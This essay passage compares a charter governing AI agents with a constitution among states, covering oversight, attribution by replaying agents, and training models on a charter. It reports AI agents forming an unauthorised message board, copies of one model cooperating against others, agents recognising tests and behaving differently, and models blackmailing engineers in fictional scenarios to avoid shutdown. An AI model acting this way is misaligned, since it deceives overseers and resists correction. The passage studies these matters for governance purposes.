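Agents can also organize very quickly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had joined their unauthorized message board within hours of its first message. The whole exchange of more than 70,000 messages and files took about five days. The American states took nine months to reach the nine ratifications their constitution needed. An adjudicator who needs a week to decide would be far too slow for agents.

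Similarity also has advantages. A developer can correct a flaw in every copy of its model at once, which nobody can do with states. Similarity might also reduce free-riding. In the earlier example, where contributions return threefold, an agent in a union of 50 gets back only six cents of each dollar it pays. But if 35 agents on one model always decide alike, they all pay or all hold back, and each gets back $2.10 for its dollar. An agent that reasoned this way would pay, although philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. The same reasoning could help the 35 agents cooperate against everyone else.

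### Members abler than the center

States differ enormously in power, but the people who run them have similar minds, so a judge can usually follow a government's argument. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability. Rost considers a future AI system that governs people much less capable than itself. A charter for agents could create the reverse situation, in which people have to oversee members more capable than themselves.

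Rost argues that safeguards such as accountability and the power to shut a system down normally work separately. They start to fail together when the people in charge can no longer follow what the system is doing, because each safeguard depends on those people being able to oversee the system.

Congress had a mild version of this problem, since it could seldom tell whether a state was really unable to pay. If one of A's agents exceeds the query limit and submits a 300-page technical argument that it was preventing a crash, a human adjudicator may be unable to judge the claim. Another AI system could help, but if it runs on the same model it may make the same error. A query limit would still be enforceable, because anyone can count queries. A duty to act in good faith would be much harder to enforce, since judging it means understanding the agent's reasons.

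A large gap in ability could also remove a member's reason to have a charter. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people need fair terms of cooperation partly because no one can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this condition would hold for AI systems that can copy themselves easily and last indefinitely. A member that the others could not restrain even by acting together would have little need to bargain with them.

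### A founding without a people

AI agents have no people who could elect a convention, whereas Chief Justice Marshall could trace the Constitution's authority to the people who had ratified it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could become a person in the political sense, even without feelings, if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. It would then have claims on a society's institutions. They do not think current systems qualify, so for now the authority for an agent charter has to come from operators, governments and the people agents affect.

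A charter for AI agents is easier to establish than one for states, because nobody has to persuade thousands of agents to ratify it. But agents also have no voters who could correct a badly run marketplace, as Little Rock's voters could by changing their school board. The charter therefore has to give customers and other outsiders a way to object.

The people who commission a charter cannot rely on agents to write protections for humans, and would have to ask for them explicitly. Only 13 of the 40 drafts in Ricaud and Galushko's experiment included any provisions about humans, partly because the instructions called for a constitution for agents and treated humans as visitors at most.

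### Blocking, recording and replaying

Other differences make a charter easier to uphold. A gateway can block some forbidden commands before they run, and a marketplace can record every message and payment. Those records are useful only if the agents cannot alter them, so someone other than the agents and their operators should keep them.

An AI agent's decision can also be rerun to find its cause, which no court could do with a state's decision. Suppose one of A's agents lies about a price, and A blames the model's developer. If the marketplace has saved the agent's memory and instructions, it can run the same situation 100 times, and then 100 more times without A's order to "win every deal". If the agent lies in 60 of the runs with the order and two of the runs without it, the order was probably the main cause.

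Replaying an agent this way would solve some attribution problems. But the developer has to keep the old version of the model available, and a capable agent might recognize the test and behave differently.

### Training a charter into its members

States cannot redesign their citizens to respect a constitution, but a developer can try to do this with a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It covers one company's models, but a developer could train a model on a shared charter in a similar way.

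Anthropic's research gives some idea of how well this might work. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training older Claude models not to do such things. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

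This suggests that a developer should teach the reasons for a charter as well as examples of compliance. Some methods evidently carry over to new situations better than others, and a good test score does not show which will work in a real marketplace.

Every developer whose models take part in a shared charter would have to train them on it, and each could teach them the interpretation that suited it best. Amendments would also take time to reach the models, unless operators put the new text in their agents' instructions.

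### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* applies this idea to agreements between states. Governments may hesitate to sign a treaty on advanced AI because checking compliance could expose their secrets, and because their rivals' agents might exploit loopholes. Under the proposal, a state would deploy agents that generally follow its instructions but refuse to do anything that violates a designated treaty. For example, if the treaty banned attacks on power grids, an agent would refuse an official's order to attack another country's grid.

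The agents could interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. The agents would have no legal duties of their own, and international law would treat their actions as those of the state that deployed them.

This would partly solve the problem of divided loyalty, because the agent would put the treaty above its operator's orders. But a state could still secretly run other agents without the restriction, so inspectors would have to check which agents it used. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. In the shared marketplace, company A could likewise replace its agents with less scrupulous ones, unless the marketplace admitted only agents it had tested for compliance.

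### Are states really so different?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that states share many of these features. A state consists of ministries, courts and provinces that often disagree. When its government changes, the new one inherits treaties it may have opposed. A state also acts only through people, such as the customs officers who charged Van Gend en Loos, and international law treats their official acts as the state's own. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about companies. A company can outlast all its original owners and employees, and a court can hold it responsible even when nobody knows which employee was at fault.

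The reply is convincing on identity. States can be counted partly because other states agree on whom to recognize, as members of the United Nations did when they gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. A marketplace could make it possible to count its members by keeping a register of operators and their agents.

The comparison between agents and states is less convincing on how quickly and easily each can multiply or disappear. Dividing a state usually takes a war or years of negotiation, while an operator can copy an agent in seconds. The United Nations has only occasionally had to decide who counts as a member, but a marketplace might have to decide every hour. A state keeps its territory, population and debts when its government changes. When an operator deletes an agent, the marketplace may have only its own records and the operator's deposit to use in dealing with the agent's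 conduct.
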